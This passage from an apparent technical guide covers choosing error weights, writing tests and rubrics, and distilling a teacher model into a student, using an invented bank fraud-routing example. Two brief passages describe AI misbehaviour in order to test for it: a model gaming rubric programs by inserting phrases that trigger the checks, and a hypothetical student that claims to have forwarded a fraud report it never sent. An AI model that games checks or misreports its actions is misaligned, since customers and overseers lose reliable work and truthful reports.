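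This assumption is optimistic, because it rules out slips on clear cases. If the manager had carelessly picked classifier 3 over classifier 2 in the first round, the search would have kept the angles from 22.5° to 67.5°, which all correspond to ratios below 2.5. Later rounds never return to discarded angles, so repeating the first round on another day would be an easy precaution.

Small test sets cause errors in the estimated weights even when every answer is right. Hiranandani and colleagues simulated people who answered with perfect consistency on two real datasets, one with 19,020 cases and one with 569. At a tolerance of 0.02 radians, the search missed the true weights in 57% of trials on the larger set and 79% on the smaller. At 0.11 radians, the failure rates fell to 0% and 7%, but they were 7% and 43% with a different setting of the underlying model. With few cases, the boundary has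 steps, and the search gets stuck on the nearest one. The bank's 50 fraud reports would support only a rough ratio.

### Summary statistics or concrete cases

All this assumes that people can compare classifiers by looking at counts. Ali and colleagues ran the first test with real users. Their ten participants, all graduates in their twenties, saw each confusion matrix as a flow chart and a bar chart. After the search had settled on a metric, the participants judged fifteen more pairs chosen at random, and the metric predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's choices. The study had no baseline, and random pairs are often easy to judge, so a crude rule that puts missed cancers first might have done nearly as well. The participants found comparing classifiers easier than naming a ratio. They also asked for rates, such as the share of cancers caught, and for a description of what each error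 would do to a patient.

One remedy is to show individual cases. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten, 2026) does this for classifiers that may answer with several labels, such as "fraud report or complaint". In one example, a precise classifier is right 80% of the time, while a cautious one gives a correct single label in 65% of cases and a correct pair of labels in another 20%. The two tie if a correct pair is worth three quarters of a correct single label, so the user's choice shows whether they value a pair at more or less than that. The cases need to be chosen carefully, because if the precise classifier happens to be right in all of them, everyone will prefer it and their choice won't show how they value a correct pair.

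### The job-matching study

Yokota and Nakao (2025), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models*, also used concrete cases, but on a much larger scale. They recruited 837 people in the United States through a crowdsourcing site and described a system that predicts which job applicants an employer will hire. Each participant answered twenty questions, choosing which of two hypothetical models they thought was better. Each question showed ten applicants with their race (Black or White), their expertise (high or low), whether the employer had hired them, and the two models' predictions, which differed for only two applicants.

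Yokota and Nakao then fitted a utility to each person's choices. If $x_{jk}$ is model $j$'s score on metric $k$ and $\beta_k$ is the weight the person gives that metric, the model's utility is $V_j = \sum_k \beta_k x_{jk}$ plus a constant, and the chance of choosing model 1 is $e^{V_1}/(e^{V_1}+e^{V_2})$. Four of the seven metrics measured performance:

- accuracy;
- sensitivity, the share of hired applicants whom the model predicted correctly;
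- specificity, the same share for applicants who were not hired;
- precision, the share of predicted hires who really were hired.

The other three measured fairness. Disparate impact compares how often the model predicts success for Black and for White applicants. Equality of opportunity makes the same comparison among applicants whom the employer hired. The third, called counterfactual fairness in the study, is the share of all applicants who have both high expertise and a favourable prediction.

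A clustering algorithm sorted the participants into five groups:

| Participants | Metrics with high weight | Metrics with low or negative weight |
|---|---|---|
| 377 | Specificity, accuracy | Precision |
| 368 | Precision | Specificity, accuracy |
| 41 | Equality of opportunity, counterfactual fairness, sensitivity | Disparate impact |
| 29 | None clearly | Counterfactual fairness, equality of opportunity, accuracy, specificity, sensitivity |
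| 22 | Disparate impact, specificity | Equality of opportunity, sensitivity |

The two large groups, 89% of the participants, had no strong leaning on fairness and nearly opposite preferences on performance. If the bank averaged weights like these, those preferences would largely cancel, and the result would show little preference on performance, where most people differ. Averaging would also hide the views of the 92 people in the small groups, who had definite and conflicting preferences on fairness.

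Sorting participants by job title would not have identified the groups, because employers and employees were spread almost evenly over the two large ones. Neither gender nor political affiliation had a notable association with any group. Some links appear in the small groups, but they are based on very few people. For example, non-white participants were almost twice as common in the group of 29 as in the whole sample, which amounts to six people.

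The study is good evidence that people weigh errors differently, but weaker evidence that they fall into five groups. Twenty choices are few for estimating seven weights, especially when the metrics overlap, and Yokota and Nakao acknowledge that they could not separate a preference for sensitivity from a preference for equality of opportunity. A negative weight on precision does not necessarily mean that anyone wants a less precise model. The preference values are also scaled so that the largest has size 1, which can make a person who chose almost at random appear to hold a strong view. The sample was also unusual, since 94.8% of participants had built at least one machine learning model.

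### Unstable answers and refusals to trade

A person's answers may change from one day to the next. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the pairs in up to ten sessions over two weeks. In the larger of their two studies, with 52 participants, people gave their usual answer at least 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86% to 88% of the time on controversial ones. The unusual answers took longer, so haste was not the cause. They came mostly when the two patients were nearly equal by the person's own standards, which fits the noise model of Hiranandani and colleagues fairly well. It also means that most of the questions in a binary search, which narrows in on close calls, fall where people are least reliable.

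Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% to 85% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% to 80% for models of different people. Much of the disagreement between models of the same person comes from the fitting, because models of an artificial respondent with a fixed rule agreed only 88% to 90% of the time. Still, a single session is weak evidence of a stakeholder's preferences.

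Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference at all. They recommend checking for this by repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order before combining anybody's answers. When they removed the least consistent raters from data on harmful prompts, the majority verdict flipped for 18.6% of the prompts. Even people who answer consistently may mean different things by the same word, as when one employee counts a disputed subscription as fraud and another doesn't.

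A linear metric also assumes that enough errors of one kind will always outweigh one error of another, but some people don't weigh errors that way. In *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis*, Boone, Mallett and colleagues (2013) offered 122 patients and professionals a bowel scan that would find one more cancer per 5,000 people screened but cause more and more false alarms. A quarter accepted every number of false alarms offered, up to 4,250. Framing played some part, since about a third of those who at first refused to trade detection for fewer false alarms agreed to after seeing slides that stressed the harms. *Public (un)willingness to trade-off benefits and harms in decisions about cancer screening* (Dennison, Wright and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,018 people in the United Kingdom in which only about a quarter weighed benefits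 against harms. Around two thirds looked mainly at deaths prevented, and the fitted model put their chance of choosing screening that had harms and no benefits at 76% to 92%.

A binary search would still return a ratio for such a person, usually at the end of the range. If it does, the bank should talk to the person, because the result may reflect a misunderstanding or a firm requirement that no exchange rate can express.

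### Costs and behaviour outside the confusion matrix

People usually choose a student model over its teacher for its price and speed, which a confusion matrix doesn't include. In *Cost and Reward Infused Metric Elicitation*, Bhateja, Hashmi and colleagues (2025) add terms for such quantities to the metric and run one binary search for each extra weight. With simulated people and synthetic data, they recovered the weights almost exactly, using 120 comparisons for four weights and 200 for six. Few customers would make that many comparisons, but the tolerance was very fine. By the same arithmetic, a tolerance of 0.05 would need about 60 comparisons for four weights.

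Other behaviour is harder to express as a rate. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) extends the method to many classes and to fairness between groups, but leaves out metrics that depend on a model's complexity or interpretability. Many classes would help the bank to some extent, because it could treat the theft of someone's savings and a disputed five-pound charge as separate classes with separate weights. But if the student passes a fraud report on correctly and tells the customer to wait a week before blocking the card, the case still counts as a true positive in the confusion matrix. Such behaviour needs written criteria and tests, though the choices can at least help to find it if the interviewer asks afterwards what else the person would have wanted to know.

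### When groups disagree

In the bowel scan study, the median patient accepted 4,250 false alarms to find one more cancer, and the median professional accepted 1,250. The median for both groups together was 2,250, which is typical of neither group. Patients and professionals don't always disagree this much. According to *Preferences of Pregnant Women and Healthcare Professionals on First‐Trimester Ultrasound Screening*, pregnant women gave sensitivity and false positives almost equal importance, while doctors rated sensitivity about 1.15 times as important.

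Before trying to settle a disagreement, the bank should check whether it changes the choice of model. It didn't for the earlier pair, where the teacher was the better choice at any weight above 1. Now suppose a new student misses 5 of the 50 fraud reports and makes 20 routine errors. The fraud team considers a missed report as bad as 4 routine errors, while customers consider it as bad as 100.

| Invented example | Reports missed | Routine errors | Cost to the fraud team | Cost to customers |
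|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 3 | 57 | 69 | 357 |
| New student | 5 | 20 | 40 | 520 |

The better choice switches from the student to the teacher at a weight of 18.5, so the fraud team, at 4, should prefer the student and customers, at 100, should prefer the teacher. Averaging doesn't resolve this, because the result depends on which scale the bank uses. The mean of the two weights is 52, which favours the teacher. The bank could equally well average the corresponding cut-offs, 1/5 and 1/101, which gives about 0.105. That is equivalent to a weight of 8.5 and favours the student.

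The bank could instead report the results separately for each group, as in the table. This takes almost no extra work once the weights exist, and it lets each group see what it stands to lose. *Clinical setting-dependent diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence and store-and-forward diabetic retinopathy screening* similarly considers its results with a missed case weighted at 10 and at 20 needless referrals. Separate reports are suitable while the groups still disagree, but the bank must still choose between the two candidates.

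A minimum standard excludes models that make too many errors of one kind. For example, the bank might rule out any model that misses more than 8% of fraud reports, whatever its other merits. This suits people who refuse to trade one kind of error for another, and it protects small groups, such as the 92 participants with views on fairness, from being outvoted. However, models get no credit for exceeding the standard, and a strict standard may exclude every candidate. Testing models against such a standard also requires more than the bank's 50 fraud reports.

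If several models pass and the groups still disagree, somebody has to choose. A named decision-maker can consider arguments that nobody quantified, and customers know who is responsible. But this person may replace everyone else's weights with their own without anyone noticing, and the bowel scan study suggests that the weights of professionals and the people they serve can differ by a factor of three or more. The decision-maker should therefore record the weight they used and which groups would have chosen differently. The bank can then use that weight to set the cut-off or include it in the student's training loss, and customers can challenge it.

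## Write required behaviour as tests and rubrics

The bank now has a weight for missed reports, but it can apply that weight only to the errors it counts. Customers and staff usually describe what they want in sentences such as "fraud reports must reach a human", and two engineers could turn that sentence into different tests. One might check that the assistant's reply mentions the fraud team, while the other checks that a case appears in the team's queue. A student model that writes "I have passed this to the fraud team" but forwards nothing would pass the first test.

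### Four parts of a requirement

The sentence becomes checkable once somebody specifies four things: the behaviour, an observable sign of it, the stress distribution (the cases in which it matters) and the limit on failures. Wang uses the first three to define off-metric loss, which is measured as the difference between teacher and student. A requirement instead limits the student's own failures, because the teacher isn't always a good standard. The bank's teacher missed 3 of 50 fraud reports, so a student that catches those three differs from the teacher by improving on it. Wang accepts this, and asks authors to separate harmful losses from acceptable narrowing, intended corrections and unmeasured differences.

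To specify the behaviour, the bank must decide what counts as a fraud report. It might define one as a message in which a customer describes a payment or login that they did not authorise, whether or not they use the word "fraud". Some cases will still be borderline. A customer who doesn't recognise a payment may have forgotten it, and a customer who sent money because a caller tricked them did authorise the payment. The fraud team should rule on such cases, since it knows which ones turn into losses, and the bank should record the rulings next to the definition in the specification. Where staff still disagree, as they might over a disputed subscription, the bank can accept either answer and leave the case out of the count.

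Forwarding messages that don't report fraud needs to be covered by a separate requirement, because a student that forwards every message never misses a report. Wang similarly advises testing models that refuse unsafe requests on both unsafe requests near the boundary and harmless requests that are hard to tell apart from unsafe ones. For the bank, the equivalent harmless cases are messages that mention fraud without reporting any, such as a question about switching on fraud alerts.

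| Invented example | Fraud reports reach a human | Other messages stay out of the queue |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Forward any message that describes a payment or login the customer did not authorise | Handle every other message without the fraud team |
| Observable sign | A case in the fraud team's queue within five minutes | No case in the queue |
| Stress distribution | Plain reports, reports without the word "fraud", reports buried in a longer message, agreed borderline cases | A sample of ordinary traffic, plus messages that mention fraud without reporting it |
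| Limit | At most 8% missed, and no plain report missed | At most 10% of ordinary traffic forwarded |

The 8% is the minimum standard from the previous section. It is stricter here than it would be on everyday reports, because the test set contains more hard cases. The 10% comes from the team's capacity. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 messages a day, of which 100 report fraud, and the team can read 300. If the model forwards all 100 reports, the team can also read 200 of the other 1,900 messages, or 10.5%. Messages that mention fraud without reporting it need a separate, looser limit, since even a good model will forward more of them.

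Wang deliberately offers no universal thresholds because a loss that is harmless in one use may be unacceptable in another. The bank therefore has to justify its own limits, and their strictness affects how many test cases it needs. It can later use the same limits as constraints when training the student.

Few teams probably have time to do all this for everything a model does. Wang suggests matching the effort to the use, so a narrow tool with stable inputs and mild consequences may need only a short statement. One line could be enough for the clerk's mail sorter. The bank should start with the few behaviours whose failure costs customers money.

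### Behavioural tests

Software testers often check a program's outputs without looking at its code. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied this practice to language models in a method called CheckList. The tester fills in a grid whose rows are capabilities, such as handling negation, names or the order of events, and whose columns are three types of test.

| Type of test | What must hold | Example for the bank |
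|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | A simple case gets the right answer | "I never made this payment to Carter's Garage" goes to the fraud team |
| Invariance | An irrelevant change leaves the answer the same | Replacing "Carter's Garage" with "Bella's Café" does not change the decision |
| Directional expectation | A relevant change does not move the output the wrong way | Adding "I've found the receipt, it was mine" does not raise the probability of fraud |

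Ribeiro and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to commercial models that label text as positive, negative or neutral. The 2019 version of Google's model failed 54.2% of minimum-functionality cases such as "The food is not poor." In an invariance test, swapping one place name for another changed its prediction on 20.8% of tweets. In a directional test, adding an insult such as "You are lame" made its score clearly more positive on 34.6% of tweets.

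Templates produce the cases in bulk. A tester writes a sentence with gaps, lists the words that can fill each gap, and generates every combination. With 5 ways of denying a payment, 8 amounts and 20 shops, the bank would get 800 messages from one template. A language model can suggest more words for the tester to accept or reject. However, the 800 messages are all variations on one sentence, so a perfect result on them is only weak evidence that the model can handle customers who write differently.

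Invariance and directional tests compare two outputs of the same model, so they can use real messages that nobody has labelled. However, a student that never forwards anything would pass every invariance test, so the bank also needs simple cases with known answers.

A test of one behaviour can reveal failures that accuracy on a slice of the data does not. Ribeiro and colleagues evaluated two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, on film reviews, and 18% of the examples contained a negation. The models were 91.5% and 93.9% accurate on those examples. Yet BERT failed 84.8% of simple sentences that ended in a negation, such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", and RoBERTa failed 7.2%. When neutral words separated the negation from the word it negated, the failure rates were 74.0% and 30.2%. Accuracy on the slice probably missed these failures because many reviews contain a "not"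 that has little effect on the verdict.

Tests still cover only what somebody thought to write. Ribeiro and colleagues gave 18 practitioners two hours to test a model that detects duplicate questions. Those without help found an average of 2.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Those who received a short list of capabilities found 5.5, and those who also had templates found 6.2. With six people in each group, the averages are rough, but most of the gain came from the list, which takes almost no effort to hand out. In a separate session of about five hours, the Microsoft team responsible for a commercial model found many bugs that its existing benchmarks had missed.

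The testers in both studies were people who build models, and they knew to try typos and negation. A fraud investigator would know that frightened customers often begin with an apology or an unrelated question, so the bank could give the investigator the list of capabilities and have an engineer turn the answers into templates.

Passing a test is also limited evidence. The commercial models correctly gave neutral labels to sentences such as "I am a black woman". Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the models were not unfair enough to fail such a simple check.

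### Expert rubrics

It is easy to check automatically whether a message reached a queue, but harder to check the quality of the advice in the assistant's reply. Evaluators use rubrics for longer answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing a model's outputs, and classifies rubrics by how finely they divide the judgement. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives separate marks for several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions.

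Two large benchmarks use yes-or-no criteria written by professionals. HealthBench covers health advice, with 5,000 dialogues and 48,562 criteria that physicians wrote for particular conversations. PRBench covers law and finance, with 1,100 tasks and 19,356 criteria. Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, describe how 182 professionals built it:

1. A lawyer or finance professional writes a question drawn from their own work or from what clients ask them.
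2. The same person writes 10 to 30 criteria for the answer. Each criterion must test one thing, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain all the information a grader needs. No two criteria may penalise the same mistake.
3. For each criterion, the writer picks one of six severity levels and then a weight within that level. Essential points get 8 to 10, important ones 4 to 7 and optional ones 1 to 3. Faults get negative weights in the same three bands.
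4. A second expert reviews and edits the work, and an automated check looks for broken rules.
5. An independent expert marks each finished criterion as valid or not. The experts agreed on 93.9% of them.
6. A language model grades each answer, one criterion at a time.

The weights are more consistent when the writer picks the level before the number, because they first have to decide whether an answer could be adequate without the point. Negative weights are for things a good answer leaves out, such as a discussion of an irrelevant tax rule.

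A language model used as a grader may be as unreliable as the model it grades. Akyürek and colleagues tested this on 101 tasks by having two experts and several models grade the same answers. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.589 between the two experts. OpenAI's o4-mini averaged 0.603 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.535. A well-chosen model grader was therefore about as good as a second expert, but the experts themselves agreed only moderately. People can accept a criterion as valid and still disagree about whether an answer meets it.

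Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that a rubric's wording and layout can change a model grader's scores, because the rubric is part of the grader's prompt. They describe yes-or-no checklists as easy to add up but coarse, written critiques as expressive but hard to turn into a number, and graded levels as a compromise. Before trusting a model grader, the bank should have its own staff grade a sample of the same answers.

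### Rubric totals as a new average

Most rubrics end in a single score. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, give the usual formula. If criterion $i$ has weight $p_i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, m_i}{\sum_{i:\,p_i>0} p_i}.$$

This is a weighted average, and it can hide a serious failure just as accuracy can. The table applies an invented rubric to three replies to a customer who reports a stolen card.

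| Criterion (invented example) | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puts the report in the fraud team's queue | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Tells the customer to freeze the card now | +8 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a time by which the team will respond | +5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a phone number for urgent help | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
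| Asks for the customer's PIN | −10 | No | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Reply A is usable but bare. Reply B leaves the report unread and reply C asks for a PIN, yet both score within 0.03 of A. Larger weights would widen the gap, but enough minor points could always close it. It is safer to treat the first and last criteria as conditions that every reply must meet, report how often each model breaks them, and use the total only to compare replies that pass.

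Breaking total scores down by subject can also reveal large gaps between models. Akyürek and colleagues automatically grouped PRBench's criteria into clusters of related capabilities. In the cluster for advanced international tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok-4 scored 0.16. This gap between two 2025 models stands out among many clusters, so it shows how wide such gaps can be rather than how wide they usually are. A firm that advises on international tax would still want to know about it.

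The weights may depend on who sets them. In PRBench, professionals wrote all the questions and criteria, including those for the 47% of legal tasks and 26% of finance tasks meant to represent users without expertise. A lawyer is well placed to judge whether an answer is legally correct. But the bowel scan study found that professionals and patients can weigh errors very differently, so clients and lawyers might also disagree about how much a plain explanation or a warning about costs should count. The bank could let its fraud team write the criteria about correct procedure and ask customers to set the weights for the rest.

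### Rubrics compiled into programs

Dhole and colleagues have a model translate the criteria once into a Python program, which then scores any number of answers without the model having to interpret the criteria again. People write the criteria, in this case one-sentence definitions of qualities such as accuracy or clarity.

The programs are fast. The quickest set averaged 0.0088 seconds per comparison, about 192 times as fast as a model grader, which took 1.688 seconds. The programs also give the same score every time, and anyone who reads Python can inspect and edit them. Unlike a weighted sum, a program can contain conditions. For example, if a patient mentions a penicillin allergy, a program can switch to checks that reward alternatives to penicillin and penalise recommending amoxicillin without a warning. The bank could handle reply B with a condition that sets the score to zero whenever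 no case appears in the fraud team's queue.

Dhole and colleagues tested the programs on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and counted how often the better answer got the higher score. Three models each wrote three versions of the program for each benchmark.

| Evaluator | Health advice (255 pairs) | Quality of arguments (94 pairs) | General helpfulness (300 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the nine programs | 53% | 91% | 75% |
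| Written criteria, graded by a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

The health result is no better than chance, given a standard error of about 3 percentage points. The test used pairs from HealthBench but replaced the physicians' detailed criteria with five general ones, so it doesn't show how well a program could apply the originals. The result for arguments looks much stronger, but 91% is the best score among nine programs, the lowest of which scored 67%, and the written criteria had a weak grader. A smaller Qwen model chose correctly in 65% of the same pairs when it answered yes or no to each criterion and in 90% when it gave marks out of ten, partly because yes-or-no answers produced 17 ties and marks out of ten produced one. On this evidence, the programs' clear advantage is speed, and their accuracy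 depends heavily on the task.

Much of the difference came from the code. One program scored the accuracy of health advice partly by searching for overconfident phrases such as "always works". It also searched for pairs of opposites such as "safe" and "dangerous", which it counted as signs of contradiction. An answer explaining that a dose is safe for adults and dangerous for infants could therefore lose points, and the code never checked whether the dose was right. The same function declared a maximum score of 20, although its parts added up to 19.

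Dhole and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to trigger the checks without giving better answers, especially if training rewards the score. A student trained on the health program might learn to add "consult your doctor" to every answer. Programs therefore suit requirements that can be checked against a plain fact, such as a case in a queue, a reply within a time limit or a request for a PIN. A person or a model grader still has to judge whether the advice fits the customer's situation.

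### Specification in a working team

Benchmarks come from organised projects with many paid experts. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) reports a twelve-week study of a smaller project. Three developers at a university were working with its teaching consultants to build a chatbot that would advise lecturers on teaching. One of the researchers joined the team, observed about 71 hours of its work and interviewed developers and experts.

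The developers wrote the first criteria themselves, using advice they found online, but realised the result was too generic. They then held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid experts, who edited the draft in a shared document. The experts made the wording more descriptive but changed little of substance. Several found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria rather than the chatbot. The experts also couldn't see how an edit changed the model grader's scores, and one of them asked to see this.

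Next, the team asked experts to rate the chatbot's answers against the criteria. Reading whole conversations, deciding which criteria applied and justifying every rating was so tedious that the developers took over. They reasoned that the workshops had taught them how an expert would judge. That may be partly true, but the study didn't compare the developers' ratings with the experts', so nobody knows how much the change affected the quality of the ratings.

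The developers also adjusted the criteria to suit their purpose, which was to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model. If nearly every answer passed a criterion, they thought it might be unimportant and tried another. This is sensible for telling two models apart, but risky before distilling one of them. If the teacher never asks for a PIN, the PIN criterion looks useless, but the student may still fail it. The bank should keep such criteria as long as failing them would matter.

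The study covered one team at one institution and ended before the chatbot went into use, so it can't show how common these habits are. But the habits arose because experts' time was scarce and the developers were always available, and those pressures are ordinary. The bank could reserve its experts for borderline cases and the criteria on which graders disagree, and let engineers check the rest.

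### Criteria that change during grading

Even people with plenty of time may not know their criteria in advance. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers set up an automatic evaluation. The model under test had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. A second model suggested criteria, which the developers edited. The developers also graded some answers as good or bad, and the software chose the checks that best matched their grades.

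Five of the nine developers wanted new criteria once they had seen new kinds of bad answer, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. Two of the five first required everything the model picked out to be a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to require this of most items rather than all. One of these two also twice mentioned giving a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

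Grading also exposed an ambiguity. All nine developers had a criterion against hashtags in the output, but one wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" altogether, while another wanted it to list "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, a line of code that looked for the symbol, which matched only the second developer's intention. More grading could not have fixed this, because every version of the check that the software generated looked only for the symbol. A few example answers next to each criterion, each marked pass or fail, would have revealed the problem sooner.

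Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if the sessions had lasted longer than 40 minutes, because the developers were adapting their criteria to the answers they saw, and a new model produces new answers. Their evidence comes from nine people and one small task, but they cite similar behaviour among teachers, who revise their marking schemes as they see more students' work.

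When the bank adds a criterion, it is usually because somebody has noticed a need that nobody had written down. This is a good reason for staff to grade some answers before they finish the specification, and one developer in the study suggested looking at 20 or more first. Relaxing "all" to "most" may correct a rule that was too strict, but it may only lower the standard to what the model can do. Staff are less likely to excuse the student if they grade its answers mixed with the teacher's, without knowing which is which. The bank can also fix the limits for its most serious requirements before anyone sees the student's results, and record who approves any later change and why. After each change, staff need to regrade the earlier answers from both models so that the teacher and the student are held to the same standard.

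## Choose training data and teacher signals that carry the behaviour

The student learns only from the prompts that the bank collects and from what the teacher returns for each token, not from the bank's written requirements. The loss can therefore keep falling while the student never learns a required behaviour. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 show several ways this happens, and some of the causes are easy to check for before training starts.

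### The missing tool-call token

A language model can forward a message by making a tool call, which is structured text that triggers an action in another program, such as opening a case in the fraud team's queue. The call begins with a special token, so whether the student forwards a message or just replies depends largely on that token's probability.

A vocabulary can contain more than 100,000 tokens, so teachers often return probabilities for only the most likely ones. *When Top-K Misses the Decision* (Shen, Chen and Mao, 2026) examined the effect on a 9-billion-parameter student with two teachers of the same size. One teacher specialised in tool calls and the other in direct replies, and each training example went to one of them. The teacher returned probabilities for its top 32 tokens at each position. The loss rescaled the student's and the teacher's probabilities so that each set summed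 to 1 over those 32 tokens, then compared them.

On 500 prompts that needed only a reply, the reply teacher's top 32 tokens held 99.99% of its probability on average. They included the tool-call token on 0.4% of the prompts, or two of the 500. This looks harmless, because the teacher gave that token an average probability of about 6 in 100 million. But the student may give it far more, as in this invented example with three tokens, of which the teacher returns two:

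| Invented example | Teacher | Student | Student, rescaled to the two returned tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks" | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| "Your" | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Tool-call token | Almost 0 | 0.30 | Left out |

After rescaling, the two models' probabilities match exactly, so the loss is zero, even though the student would open an unneeded call 30% of the time. The KL divergence from teacher to student over all three tokens is 0.36.

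In the experiment, the omission worked in one direction only:

1. On prompts that needed a tool call, the tool-call teacher ranked the token first every time, so training made it more likely.
2. On prompts that needed a reply, the token was almost always missing from the top 32, so the loss put no direct downward pressure on it.
3. One student learned from both kinds of prompt, and the upward pressure carried over to prompts that needed only a reply.
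4. After training, the student made unneeded calls on 14.2% of the test cases that needed only a reply.

A single model trained on written examples of both kinds made unneeded calls in 4.9% of such cases, but it made only 75.5% of the needed calls, compared with the student's 91.5%. Returning more of the teacher's tokens is an inefficient remedy, because the reply teacher typically ranked the tool-call token at about 236th, and even the top 256 tokens left it out on 47.8% of reply prompts.

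To test whether the missing token was a cause, Shen and colleagues added it back with the teacher's exact score, at the first position of each reply in one set of runs and at every position in another.

| Training signal on reply prompts | Unneeded calls | At the start of the answer | Later in the answer | Needed calls made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 32 tokens only | 14.2% | 13.4% | 0.8% | 91.5% |
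| Token restored at the first position | 13.5% | 3.1% | 10.4% | 91.5% |
| Token restored at every position | 3.7% | 3.1% | 0.7% | 79.1% |

Restoring the token to the teacher's list at the first position taught the student not to begin with a call. But a few words into the reply, the token was missing from the list again, and the loss did not lower its probability there. The student therefore started with ordinary text and made the call afterwards. Testing only the first token would have suggested success, because the error rate there fell from 14.5% to 3.4%.

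When Shen and colleagues instead added a different token to which the teacher gave a similar probability, unneeded calls were still 13.3%, so the improvement did not come just from a longer list. A fixed penalty on the tool-call token also did little (12.9%), but they tried only one strength, and requirements can enter the training loss in other ways. These controls are good evidence that the omission was one cause of the unneeded calls. Shen and colleagues did not train a student on the full vocabulary, so we don't know how much of the 14.2% the omission caused.

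The full restoration also lowered the share of needed calls that the student made by 12.4 percentage points. The same parameters handle prompts that need a call and prompts that don't, so training against calls on the second kind also reduces them on the first. The student had mostly become less likely to make calls at all. It was hardly better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, with the AUC at the first token rising only from 0.969 to 0.973. In longer conversations with tools, the share of tasks it completed exactly fell from 7.0% to 3.4%.

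A milder remedy is to have the teacher score the student's own top 32 tokens as well. Any token that the student overuses is likely to be on that list, so nobody has to name it in advance. The two lists overlap, so together they averaged only 38.9 distinct tokens, but each training step took 16% longer. Unneeded calls fell to 7.4% and needed calls to 87.0%, while exact success in longer conversations dropped to 4.1%. With a student and teachers from the Llama family, the same change cut unneeded calls from 28.8% to 11.1% and needed calls from 97.3% to 91.2%.

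Suppose the bank's students had the Qwen error rates, and a tool call forwarded a message to the fraud team. The original student would miss 8.5% of fraud reports and forward 14.2% of other messages. The student trained on both lists would miss 13.0% and forward 7.4%. The bank allows at most 8% and 10%, so the original fails both limits and the other student fails the first. On a day with 100 reports and 1,900 other messages, the two students would do equal harm if missing a report were about 29 times as bad as forwarding a message needlessly. The bank considers it 100 times as bad, which favours the original student, but that student would forward about 361 messages and the fraud team can read only 300.

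The bank could also shift the balance after training by subtracting a constant from the token's score at the start of each answer. This needs no retraining, but it requires control over how the model generates text and a separate set of cases for choosing the constant. Before any of this, the bank can list the token that starts each required action and run the teacher on a few hundred prompts of each kind. If the token is missing from what the teacher returns, the bank will find out before paying for training.

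### Agreement inside wrong answers

Even a complete set of probabilities may not correct the student, because the teacher scores each token based on everything the student has already written, as in the earlier frying-pan example. *Outcome-Confounded Local Supervision in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) measured how often the teacher and student agree in failed answers.

A student with 8 billion parameters wrote 1,024 answers to mathematics problems, and a teacher with 32 billion scored every token. If $w$ is the teacher's probability for a token divided by the student's, Ma's measure of disagreement is

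$$d = w - 1 - \ln w,$$

which is zero when the two probabilities are equal. The models count as agreeing when $d$ is at most 0.15. In practice, this means that the teacher's probability is between about 0.55 and 1.65 times the student's. Ma then sorted the tokens by whether the models agreed and whether the final answer was right:

| Share of all tokens | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
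|---|---|---|
| Models agree | 24.58% | 67.84% |
| Models disagree | 1.61% | 5.96% |

The 67.84% partly reflects how often the student failed. It solved only 36% of the problems, and its wrong answers were 1.6 times as long as its right ones, so about 74% of all tokens were in wrong answers. More importantly, the models agreed almost as often in wrong answers (92% of tokens) as in right ones (94%). A low loss on a piece of text is therefore almost no evidence that the text leads to a right answer.

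A teacher that agrees with parts of a wrong answer isn't necessarily mistaken, because the steps before the error may be sound and the steps after it may follow correctly from a false premise. But the scores don't show where the error is. In one 2,666-token answer that ended in 16 instead of 14, the models agreed on 93.7% of the tokens.

A teacher that reliably solves a problem from the beginning may still fail to correct a student halfway through a bad attempt. To check whether the teacher couldn't solve the problems, Ma had it attempt each one four times and repeated the experiment on the 1,033 that it solved every time. The student now got 86.9% right. Because there were fewer wrong answers, the tokens in them on which the models agreed fell to 14.76% of all tokens, but within those answers the models still agreed on about 93% of tokens.

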